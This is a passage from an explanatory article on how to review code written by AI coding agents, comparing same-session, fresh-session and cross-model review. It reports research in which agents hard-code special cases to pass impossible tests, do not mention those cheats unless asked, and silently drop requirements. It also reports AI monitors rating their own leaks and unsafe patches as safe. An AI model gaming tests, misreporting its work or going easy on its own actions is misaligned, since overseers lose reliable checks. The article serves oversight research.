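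Another defect affected Open Library's searches, which use a search server called Solr. Solr can group results by category, or facet, so that users can narrow them down. The agent's loop was supposed to request four categories but wrote each one to the same dictionary key. In simplified form, with invented category names:

```python
params = {}
for name in ["author", "language", "subject", "year"]:
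    params["facet.field"] = name
```

A dictionary holds one value per key, so each pass through the loop replaced the previous category, and only "year" was left. Every search query was missing the other three categories. The loop appeared to handle all four, which hid the loss. No error appeared because Python lets a program overwrite a key's value, and a query with one category is still valid. The search would still return books, so a test that only checked for books would pass. A reader with little knowledge of the project could catch this by knowing how dictionaries work and how many categories the query should contain.

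The remaining defect was in NodeBB, forum software that can store data in Redis, a database that keeps values under named keys. An agent changed how NodeBB confirms email addresses, and the new code no longer wrote a key that three files still read. According to GitHub, this would have silently broken the confirmation interface and the code that cleans up afterwards.

The connection between the files was hidden because they shared data through the Redis database. No function call linked the code that wrote the key to the code that read it, so a compiler would not have reported an error. Redis returns an empty value for a missing key, which the reading code could easily treat as "this user has no confirmation pending". If the test for the confirmation page writes the key during setup, it will pass even when nothing in the real program writes it.

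A reader had to know that other files used the key. The diff wouldn't show those files if the agent hadn't edited them. Searching the repository for the key's name would usually find them, but a simple search can miss them if the program assembles the name from several pieces.

GitHub chose these examples to promote a product for which it also reports better benchmark results, and it doesn't say how many of the critic's other objections were wrong. The examples are good illustrations but don't show how common such defects are. Two of them also involve a wrong assumption, one that something would keep the scheduler running and the other that no other code needed the Redis key.

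### How a wrong assumption gets into the tests

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published notes on his experience of programming with agents. The Decoder reports that the errors he sees are now mostly subtle conceptual ones, like those of "a slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev", rather than simple syntax errors. The most common, as quoted in *There is no skill in AI coding*, is that models "make wrong assumptions on your behalf and just run along with them without checking". He adds that they don't seek clarification or point out inconsistencies. This is one experienced programmer's impression, not a count.

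Suppose a user asks an agent to delete accounts that have been inactive for a year. "Inactive" could mean that nobody has logged in or that nobody has bought anything. The agent finds a `last_login` field in the database and uses it without mentioning the choice. It then adds a nightly job, a warning email and a page for administrators, all based on `last_login`. Finally it writes a test:

```python
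def test_inactive_account_is_deleted():
    account = make_account(last_login=days_ago(400))
    delete_inactive_accounts()
    assert not exists(account)
```

The test passes, and it is useful because it would fail if the job deleted nothing. But the expected result comes from the agent's own reading of "inactive", so the test can only confirm that the code follows that reading. A customer whose subscription renews automatically might not log in for years, and the job would delete that account. No test includes such a customer, because the agent chose the test accounts based on the same reading.

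A reviewer who compares the code with the tests will find that they agree. To find the problem, the reviewer has to go back to the request, and in this case probably to the person who made it. By then, a correction may mean changing the job, the email and the administrators' page. GitHub says assumptions made early, especially during planning, "become dependencies" for later work. Addy Osmani calls this "assumption propagation" in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, and says a developer may not notice until several pull requests later.

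Sometimes the agent considers the right reading of a request and then drops it. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, found DeepSeek V4 Flash doing this in the same cattrs task in which GPT-5.5 bypassed a hook. The task included a method, `refine`, that takes new data for the fields that failed to convert. The request said `refine` should fix those fields "while preserving structured fields", which means leaving the already converted fields unchanged.

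The model's first design, which was correct, applied the new data only to the failed fields. But if the new data left out one of those fields, that field's original error message would be lost. Nobody had asked the model to keep the message, but it switched to a design that did, by merging the new data with the whole original input. This meant new data could overwrite a field that had converted correctly. In its reasoning, the model wrote that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The finished code failed two of the 69 tests used to score the task.

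Those tests came from the benchmark. If the model had written the only tests, they would probably have followed its own interpretation.

Wang and Zhang call this specification satisficing, after the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for a good-enough option. They list four types of reason: the requirement can be read another way, the awkward cases won't come up, a weaker version will do, or the requirement conflicts with another one. *TestJack* (2026), which audits coding benchmarks, suggests why agents may skip a requirement they recognise but nobody has spelled out. Training that rewards passing tests gives no credit for untested behaviour, and agents' standing instructions often call for minimal changes.

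Asking the agent to look for mistakes does little about this, since it has already accepted the choice. Wang and Zhang tried it with GPT-5.6 Luna on 113 tasks, just before the agent started writing code. The agent solved 43.4% of the tasks with no intervention and 44.2% when told to check its plan for mistakes. They also tried a message presented as coming from the people who wrote the task and might revise it. The agent had to say where it had concluded that a requirement could be handled differently, then recheck each of those choices against the request. With this message, it solved 49.6% of the tasks.

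The comparison of wordings is tentative because the gap between 44.2% and 49.6% is only six tasks and comes from single runs. The overall gain is better supported because it comes from four runs of each setup, in which the full method averaged 50.2% and the unmodified agent 44.3%.

### Do agents ask when a request is unclear?

An agent could avoid many of these problems by asking a question. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether models ask, using 500 real software issues and shortened versions with important details removed. When models were told only that they could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask on 44% of the shortened issues, Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 81% and Qwen 3 Coder on all of them.

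Stronger encouragement had mixed effects. When told that asking questions was critical to success, Claude Sonnet 4 missed only 18% of the incomplete issues, but Qwen 3 Coder still never asked. Llama 3.1 70B missed only 6%, but it also asked questions about 93% of the complete issues, so it was hardly detecting missing information. These models are now old.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested newer ones on 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. People had removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task. One database question asked about "quick pit stops", for instance, but no document said how short a quick stop was. The agents had a tool for asking a simulated human, who answered if the question addressed one of the gaps. For the software tasks, the results were these:

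| Model | Tasks solved with all information | Tasks solved with the option to ask | Share of gaps the model resolved by asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The number of solved tasks fell sharply partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. If an agent had an independent 60% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four about 13% of the time. The last column is therefore a better guide to how often agents ask, and it is still low. The range was wider for database queries, from 14.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex to 61.2% for Claude Opus 4.6.

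Many of the gaps became apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved only 11% of the gaps when it had the description of a database task but could not inspect the database. A reviewer who reads only the request may similarly fail to notice that anything is missing.

An agent that guesses can still produce code that runs without errors. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) altered 51 data-science tasks to make it unclear which quantity the agent should predict. One task was originally to predict the `count` column in bicycle rental data. The researchers renamed this column `val_1`, added an equally plausible `val_2`, and asked the agent to "predict value".

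Five agents, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the wrong column in 39% to 63% of the ambiguous tasks, about what guessing would produce. No agent could have known the right column, but they all failed to flag the ambiguity in these cases. The programs ran, the models trained, and the results were in the right format. Letting agents ask one question recovered much of the lost performance, but prompts that encouraged questions also led them to ask about clear tasks.

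In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models under more favourable conditions. They built 100 tasks from paid jobs on the freelance site Upwork and instructed each agent to question a simulated client before starting. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without contacting the client, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when given the complete requirements from the start. The figures for GLM-5.3 Flash were 5%, 39% and 71%. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models that questioned the client, completing 67% (95% interval 58% to 76%).

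The lowest figures exaggerate the effect of ordinary ambiguity, because the missing details included how to run the software and how to format its output. An agent that guessed these wrong could fail the tests even if its program was otherwise sound. The agents were also told to ask questions, so we don't know whether they would have asked unprompted. Still, the experiment shows that current models can recover much of the missing information when someone makes clarification a separate step.

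### Special cases and weakened tests

In the cases so far, the tests missed the fault by accident, but an agent that has to make a failing test pass can also change the test or fit the code to it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats these as separate kinds of behaviour. Changing the test includes editing its expected values or sample data, or marking it to be skipped. Fitting the code means writing code that works only for the inputs in the visible tests.

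Take the two-currency test for the lamp. The proper repair is to include the currency in the cache key. An agent could instead empty the cache between the two calls in the test, or delete the second assertion. It could also leave the test alone and add this to the start of the function:

```python
if product == "lamp" and currency == "USD":
    return 100
```

The test now passes, but every other product still has the bug. A reviewer who checks only whether the agent edited the tests won't find anything.

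*ImpossibleBench* (2025) introduced a way to measure how often models cheat on tests. It alters the tests for a programming task so that no correct solution can pass, so any pass must involve cheating. Frontier models cheated often, and stronger ones generally cheated more.

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) applied the method to three Claude models. In some tasks one expected value was wrong, and in others two tests contradicted each other. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks, or 21.7% (95% interval 16.3% to 28.2%). Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%), so in this case cheating didn't simply rise with ability. All the passes were on tasks with one wrong value, and Sonnet passed 43% of those.

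Ghosh collected 55 cheats, including those from later runs with a warning about monitoring. Every one was a special case in the code, and none left an edited test behind. In 16 of them, the agent wrote the special case into its first version, before running any tests, so a reviewer can't count on failed attempts as a warning.

When Ghosh requested final reports, the agents named the special case in all 55 instances. Without being asked, Sonnet mentioned none of its 47, Opus none of its 5, and Haiku 2 of its 3. They weren't necessarily hiding it, because the run ended as soon as the agent submitted passing code, and Sonnet and Opus mostly wrote no visible text. Still, a reviewer who doesn't ask for an account of the tests may never get one.

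These figures don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where most tests can be passed honestly. According to a summary of Anthropic's system card in *Reward Hacking*, telling Claude Mythos Preview not to cheat lowered its cheating rate on another set of impossible coding problems from 37.5% to 20.0%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate fell from 45.0% to 37.5%.

Cheating can also take a lot of code. In one SpecBench task, an agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of the test inputs and their answers. In a long diff, a reviewer could easily mistake it for substantial work.

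### Questions to put to a change

Wang and Zhang's experiment somewhat supports asking an agent where it departed from the request instead of whether it made a mistake. The other questions are based on how the defects arose, and answering most of them requires looking outside the diff.

- What does this result depend on besides its inputs? If the code stores the result, the key should include everything that can change it.
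- What happens on the second call? Try different values without restarting the program or clearing its data.
- What else reads or writes this data? Search the whole repository for the name of the key, field or global variable, especially if the change removes a write.
- If this code did nothing, how would anyone notice? Check that the scheduler ran a job and that the query contains all four categories, not merely that neither raised an error.
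- Which words in the request could mean something else, and who chose the meaning? If it was the agent, ask the person who made the request.
- Where did the agent decide that a requirement could be handled differently? Ask for each requirement, the choice and the reason, then compare them with the original wording.
- Where did the expected values in the tests come from? They should come from the request or another independent source, not from the output of the new code. GitHub's critic can review tests before the agent runs them, so that a flawed assertion doesn't turn into evidence that everything works.
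- Did the change edit, skip or loosen any existing test? If so, the agent should explain what was wrong with the test.
- Does the code treat any value from the tests specially? Run it on a similar input that appears in none of them, such as the dollar price of a chair.

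## Does a fresh session of the same model catch what the author's session missed?

When an agent uses `last_login` to decide which accounts are inactive, its reasons for that choice stay in the conversation. If the user asks the same session to check the code, the model reviews it with its own argument for `last_login` still in context. A fresh session gets the code without that argument, so it may be more likely to identify other possible meanings of "inactive".

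A conversation can also accumulate failed fixes. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes a ten-turn chat in which GPT-4 wrote a genetic algorithm, a program that improves a population of candidate solutions. The first six turns went well. The user then reported that the population had five or seven candidates instead of ten. GPT-4's fix introduced a new bug, its later patches each produced another wrong count, and the user asked for a summary to take to a new chat. One conversation with an old model is weak evidence, and GPT-4 might have written the same bugs in the new chat.

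### Early work on self-correction

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that asking a model to reconsider its answer often made the result worse. The models answered a question, criticised their answer and then answered again. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds. Earlier studies had reported gains, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never had the chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

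When GPT-4 repaired its own code, its weak point was diagnosing the failure. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, gave GPT-4 programs it had written that had failed their tests. When GPT-4 explained the failure itself, 33.3% of the repaired programs passed, compared with 52.6% when a human programmer explained it.

Neither result shows that the conversation is to blame. A model can miss its own mistake because it doesn't know any better, in which case a new session will miss it too. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to separate the two explanations by inserting the same error in two places. In one version the user's message contained the wrong statement, for example that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the model's own reply contained it, and the model carried on writing from there. Tsui calls the difference the blind spot:

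blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reached the right answer 80% of the time when the user made the error, but only 28% of the time when the error was in its own reply, its blind spot would be 65%, the relative drop in accuracy. The average across 14 open models was 64.5%. These models weren't trained in step-by-step reasoning, as most current coding models are, and Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples that contain almost no self-corrections. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

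That result is weaker evidence for a fresh session than it looks, because Tsui had inserted errors that the models could mostly recognise. He also collected mistakes that models had made in maths and factual answers and had not corrected on their own, then showed them to the same models as someone else's work. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The rate may differ for code, and a reviewer that can run the program has more evidence to work with. But if the rate for code is at all close, a fresh session will miss most of what the author's session missed.

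### The same action in the model's reply and in a new conversation

Tsui's models kept writing without being asked for a review. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), a team from Anthropic and the research training programme MATS, asked models for reviews. They studied models as monitors, which rate an action so that someone can decide whether to allow it.

Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation presents it as the model's own. To study this bias, researchers presented the same action in three ways. In the baseline, the user started a new conversation with a message that included the action and asked for a rating. In the "previous turn" format, the action appeared in the model's earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model produced the action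 and rated it in one reply.

The four main datasets covered code and the use of tools:

- **Correctness of code.** Models wrote patches for SWE-bench issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, then rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The projects' tests supplied the truth.
- **Risk of code.** The researchers added fake maintainers' comments to the repositories, asking for unsafe practices such as database queries that an attacker could hijack. They kept only the patches in which the model had gone along with this. The model then rated the security risk or decided whether to approve the pull request.
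- **Leaks by email.** A model handling a company's email, under threat of replacement, could forward confidential documents to outsiders.
- **Computer use.** The researchers wrote 200 scenarios, half of them about phishing or scam emails. The actions here did not come from the models under test.

The clearest numbers come from Khullar and colleagues, who had GPT-5 rate its own patches. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. GPT-5 scored 0.99 in a new conversation (the baseline), 0.92 when the patch was in its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. It therefore misranked about 1 pair in 100 in a new conversation and 11 in 100 in the same turn. Compared with the baseline, ratings rose more for faulty patches than for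 correct ones, which made the faulty ones harder to pick out.

In one of the settings with unsafe code, a monitor was five times as likely to approve the patch when the conversation presented it as the monitor's own. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline and 0 after committing the leak itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the work, reported that models rated clicking a phishing link 20% less risky after the researchers had forced them to click it.

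The bias appeared in every model but not in every setting, and its size varied considerably. In a side task, models rated the harmfulness of essays they hadn't written. When an essay was presented as the model's own, Claude 3.5 Haiku was more lenient by 0.74 points out of 10, but seven of the ten models were harsher, including GPT-5 by 0.65 points and Gemma 3 27B by 2.42. GPT-5 was harsher on these essays even though it was lenient towards its own faulty patches. Khullar and colleagues also varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating risky code, and found that more reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias.

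Telling the model who wrote the code doesn't cause the bias either. In the baseline format, Khullar and colleagues told the model that it had written an insecure patch, told it that another model had, or said nothing about the author. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other across the three versions. Adding "another AI wrote this" to a review request is therefore unlikely to reduce the bias much, and moving the code to a new conversation reduces it more.

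One reader of the LessWrong post about the paper, *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, asked whether the leniency came from the process that led to the action or just from repeating the content in the conversation. Repetition alone doesn't fit the results well, because the leniency often shrank or vanished when the researchers put another model's patch in place of the model's own earlier reply. Something about having generated the patch seems to matter, perhaps the familiarity of the model's own wording, but the experiments don't show what it is.

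### Why a test on fixed examples can mislead

Suppose a team wants its agent to rate each patch and hold back any that score below 6. To test this rule, the team collects patches written by other models and by people, puts each in the agent's previous turn as if the agent had written it, and compares the ratings with test results. Faulty patches score low, so the team adopts the rule. In daily use, the agent rates patches it has just written. It rates the faulty ones higher than it did in the trial, so more of them reach 6 than the team expected.

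The figures for code correctness follow this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 had an AUROC of 0.99 on GPT-5's patches, even in the two formats that presented them as Claude's own work, while GPT-5 scored 0.89 and 0.92 in those formats. This gap alone could reflect a difference between the models rather than an effect of authorship. But Khullar and colleagues also had the models rate one another's patches, and the inflation occurred mostly where a model rated its own.

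There are reasons to be cautious about the exact sizes. A baseline of 0.99 is remarkably high for predicting whether a patch passes hidden tests, and it seems inconsistent with the BOBA study, in which most models accepted the great majority of wrong implementations. Both results could be right, because a model can rank programs well and still accept too many wrong ones. In the computer-use settings, the model judged a hypothetical action in the baseline but one already taken in the other formats, so more than authorship changed. Khullar and colleagues also tested only short tasks, not long agent sessions, and their newest models date from August 2025.

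### A fresh session looking for planted errors

A review needs to tell the author what is wrong as well as give a rating. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested how well reviews identify errors, using the 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 and the 150 planted errors. One of the ten pieces of code calculated business days. Python numbers the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and one planted error changed the weekend check from "5 or more" to "6 or more", so the function counted Saturdays as working days.

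Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each piece three times under each condition: in the same session, in a fresh session with only the work, and in a fresh session that also had the request. Song also tried a second pass in the same session, asking the model after its first review to look again, especially at parts it hadn't mentioned. The prompts told the model to look for factual mistakes, contradictions, problems that would arise in a real environment, anything a reader could misunderstand, and omissions. Each piece contained one planted error of each kind.

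A program then matched findings to errors. According to Song's later description, a finding earned 3 points for naming the exact line or 1 point for a line within five of it, up to 4 points for sharing keywords with the answer list, and 1 point for the right type of error. Two points were enough for a match. The results, after a correction, were these:

| Reviewer (Claude Opus 4.6) | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 in each run |
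|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 37.2%, 25.0%, 23.7% |
| Same session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 25.7%, 28.6%, third run excluded |
| Fresh session with request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 23.8%, 20.8%, 26.9% |
| Same session, second pass | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 18.7%, 22.5%, 23.9% |

(Song calculated F1 for each review and then averaged, so it differs slightly from the harmonic mean of the other two columns.)

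Review in a fresh session scored 1.5 points higher than review in the author's session (p = 0.26). A gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the two kinds of review were equally good. Scores varied much more between runs of the same fresh-session set-up, which scored 37.2% in one run and 23.7% in another.

On code alone, the fresh session scored 40.7% and the same session 37.0%. The fresh session found more of the critical errors (40% against 32%) but fewer of the major and minor ones. Both reviewers did badly on problems in a real environment, the type closest to hidden state, with 13% for the fresh session and 18% for the same session. Song didn't test any of these smaller differences, and with ten pieces of code or 30 errors of a type, they could easily be chance.

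### The audit

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, made a much stronger claim, that fresh-session review had a clear advantage over same-session review (p = 0.008). But the test behind it used only the first run, in which the fresh session did unusually well.

While reusing the data for the study of other companies' models, published in October 2026, Song found a worse problem. In the third run of same-session reviews, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. The script, or the session running it, could have made up the findings. Song could not confirm that they were unedited output from a review and excluded the run. It had scored only 19.4%, so removing it raised the same-session average from 24.5% to 27.1%. The fresh session's advantage is statistically significant only if the run is included (p = 0.043), so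 the original conclusion depends on data that nobody can verify.

The remaining same-model records have problems too. Claude Code copied the reviews into structured files without keeping the raw output, and in several runs all 30 files have the same timestamp. Song calls these records "unverified rather than known to be clean". Nobody recorded the exact prompts these sessions received. Claude also wrote the pieces, planted the errors and wrote the analysis scripts. Song is the sole author of all the papers, and none has been peer reviewed. Song deserves credit for publishing the correction, but another team would need to repeat the experiment before readers could rely heavily on its results.

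Language is a further complication. The pieces and the answer list are in Korean, but in the first run 20 of the 30 reviews by the artifact-only fresh session were in English, while most of the other reviews were in Korean. An English finding shares few keywords with a Korean answer list. If it names a line three away from the error, it earns 2 points and counts if it gets the type right, but earns only 1 and probably doesn't count if it gets the type wrong, however good the explanation. This would lower the fresh session's score, but the model may also reason better in English, which would raise it. Song can't say which effect is larger.

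Song's data also show how much the errors found by fresh-session and same-session reviews overlap. Of the errors found by at least one of two reviews, both reviews found 59.9% when one was fresh-session and the other same-session, 52.2% when both were fresh-session, and 61.8% when both were same-session. A fresh session did catch some errors that the author's session missed. But its findings differed from those of the author's session no more than from those of another fresh session, so any second review by the same model might have done as well.

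### Looking again

The only difference that held up after the audit is between the fresh session and the second pass in the same session (28.6% against 21.7%, p = 0.004 after correction for three comparisons). Song concludes that a second review should come from a fresh session. But the second pass may have done better than its score suggests. Song prompted the model to concentrate on things it hadn't yet pointed out, and the second pass returned about as many findings as a single review (5.5 against 5.6 per piece). This suggests that Song scored only the second list. If so, a model that followed the prompt and left out errors it had already reported would have lost credit for them.

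The results look better when the lists are combined. In the first run, one same-session review and one second pass together matched 53 of the 150 errors. A single same-session review matched about 42 on average, but the comparison is rough because that average covers two runs.

In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), Song tested extra review rounds with fresh sessions, this time with prompts and reviews in Korean. In one set-up, the second reviewer saw the questions from the first round. In another, it also saw answers from a separate session playing the author. In the third, it saw only the work, and Song pooled its findings with those of the first review.

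| Review | Planted errors found, out of 5 | False findings | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fresh review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 29.7% | 37.6% |
| Second round with questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 19.7% | 29.3% |
| Second round with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 20.4% | 30.3% |
| Two separate fresh reviews, pooled | 3.10 | 9.70 | 16.8% | 26.3% |

The 37.6% for one fresh review isn't an improvement on the earlier 28.6%, because Song had changed the matching program to handle Korean word endings better.

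In every case, a second round found more errors but lowered F1, because false findings grew faster. With questions and answers, the second round found 0.37 new errors per piece and added 3.24 false findings, about nine for each real error. Song thinks a reviewer that has already reported the easy errors is under pressure to report something, and cites one piece of code where only one of seven new findings was real. Some reviewers also began to criticise the answers instead of the work.

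Song advises reviewing once and stopping. That is right if false alarms are a serious problem, but a team checking a payment system might be willing to read nine bad comments to find one more bug. The precision figures for the pooled reviews are also too low, because when both reviews found the same error, the repeat counted against them. Without the repeats, precision is about 24% for the pooled pair and 34% for the single review, a smaller gap than the table suggests.

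An alternative is to run three separate fresh reviews and keep only the findings that at least two of them report. This raised F1 from 37.6% to 39.3%, a small gain for three times the work. All these figures predate the audit, which covered other records.

### Why leniency needn't mean missed errors

Khullar and colleagues found a clear benefit from a new conversation, while Song found hardly any, but the first experiment measured the model's verdicts and the second measured the problems it listed. A model that rates its own patch 8 instead of 4 has become more lenient, and a lenient reviewer who must approve or reject code will let more faulty code through. Song's reviewers had to list problems, and they always had many to list. A lenient reviewer can still notice a specific error, such as the incorrect weekend check.

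Song's planted errors also didn't come from the conversation; according to the run logs, Claude inserted them in separate sessions after the work was finished. The conversation about business days contained no argument for ignoring Saturdays, so removing it did not remove any justification for the error. Song's published prompt also pastes the work into the user's message, even in the same-session review. Khullar and colleagues put the action in the user's message in their strict baseline, and they found the most leniency when the model had just generated the action itself. By their account, Song's same-session reviewer had little reason to be lenient.

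The same-session reviewer also had the request, while the higher-scoring fresh session did not. If knowing the request helps, this difference may have hidden some of the benefit of a new context. The fresh session that got the request scored lower, at 23.8%, which suggests otherwise. However, the gap between the two fresh sessions isn't quite significant (p = 0.057), and their prompts differed in wording. Most of the planted errors, such as wrong numbers or contradictions, were also detectable without the request.

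Real assumptions are often different. A reviewer can spot the mistake about inactive accounts only by comparing the code with the user's request, so a fresh session needs that request but not the agent's reasons for choosing `last_login`. Sharing the request without the agent's reasons seems the sensible default for a fresh session. Neither experiment tested this on errors a model made by misreading a request, where it ought to help most.

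Keeping the old conversation can help with repairs. In *A-ProS* (2026), models submitted programs to an automatic judge and had three more attempts after feedback. A pairing of GPT-5 with a DeepSeek model solved 40.4% of the problems when it kept the conversation between attempts, and 29.8% when the researchers cleared it each time. The model didn't have to assess its own work because the judge did that, and the record of failed attempts could help it avoid repeating them. An agent can use a fresh session to look for faults in a change and the original session to fix the ones that turn out to be real.

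## Does a reviewer from a different model family catch more?

A fresh session of the same model starts without the earlier conversation, but the model still has the same training and any gaps in it. A model from another developer was trained on partly different data, which is why GitHub pairs Copilot with a reviewer from another model family.

A second model could add a lot, depending on how many of the errors missed by the first model it finds. Suppose two reviewers each miss 60% of the errors in a program. If they miss errors independently, both miss a given error 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so together they find 64% instead of 40%. If they always miss the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing.

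### Programs that fail together

Engineers tried a similar approach in the 1970s with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs every version on each input, and the system uses the majority's answer. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their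 outputs with a trusted version's.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. To see how many joint failures chance would produce, take each program's own failure rate, p₁ to p₂₇:

P(no program fails) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

expected joint failures = 1,000,000 × [1 − P(no program fails) − P(exactly one fails)]

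Independent programs would have failed together 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The students' programs failed together about ten times as often.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a line, remembered that the angle could be 0 degrees but forgot 180. Students at both universities made the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that testing may remove individual slips but leave common misconceptions behind. If so, the same should apply to an agent's code, which has usually passed its tests before anyone reviews it.

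*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 23 models in five agent tools. Each model wrote the program in three languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the first 200 tests. In a million further inputs, two or more of the 48 failed on the same input 429 times, against 115 expected by chance. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, but the specification needed the smallest circle that contains them. For a long, flat triangle, the circle through the points is much larger.

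Changing the agent tool made identical failures only a little less common. When two programs both had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same tool and 55% of pairs from different tools. However, none of the 11 Codex programs that passed the first tests failed on any of the million inputs. A GPT model might therefore have caught the circle mistake in another model's program, either because its training differed or because it was better at this task.

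Voting also helped, despite the shared mistakes. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, and groups of three failed on 131. One very bad program accounted for more than half of the single programs' failures, and in a group of three the other two could outvote it. Voting didn't help when two of the three shared a mistake. Groups that failed at all failed on about 416 inputs on average, close to the worst group's 419.

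This evidence applies to code review only indirectly, because a reviewer doesn't write a separate program. Someone who would have made a mistake may still notice it in another person's code. But a reviewer that also assumes the circle through the three points is the right one will probably approve the code.

### Language models that share wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models from different companies make the same mistake. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a larger dataset, with 349 models and ten options for most questions, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with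 13% expected from random choice.

Coming from the same company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points in the first dataset and 7 in the second, after adjusting for accuracy and other characteristics. More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

The comparison with random choice overstates the problem, though. Some wrong options are tempting to anyone, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer count as sharing an error. The models are also old, and none of the questions involved reviewing code.

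Newer studies give mixed evidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. However, at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges' errors stayed correlated when the researchers switched to each vendor's more expensive model.

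By contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models check agents' coding work against lists of criteria. The mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 20.6% on average, but that may still be more than chance would produce. If overlap means the errors two models share as a fraction of all errors either one makes, and each model is wrong a fifth of the time, independent errors would overlap by 11%.

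In code review, unlike in voting on exam questions, a finding from a minority of reviewers is useful as long as someone checks it. If one reviewer of fifteen reports that a cache key lacks the currency, a test with two currencies can settle the matter without a vote.

### Other models reviewing Claude's work

Song makes the most direct comparison for review. Three models from other developers looked for the 150 errors planted in the 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6. Each model reviewed every piece three times with the original request and three times without it.

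| Reviewer | Had the request | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | no | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | no | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |

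GPT-5.4 scored highest, but its lead over the fresh Claude session wasn't statistically significant, with or without the request (p = 1.00 both times, after correction for nine comparisons). With only 30 pieces and scores that varied so much from run to run, the experiment could easily miss a real difference of three or four points, so the result doesn't show that the two are equally good.

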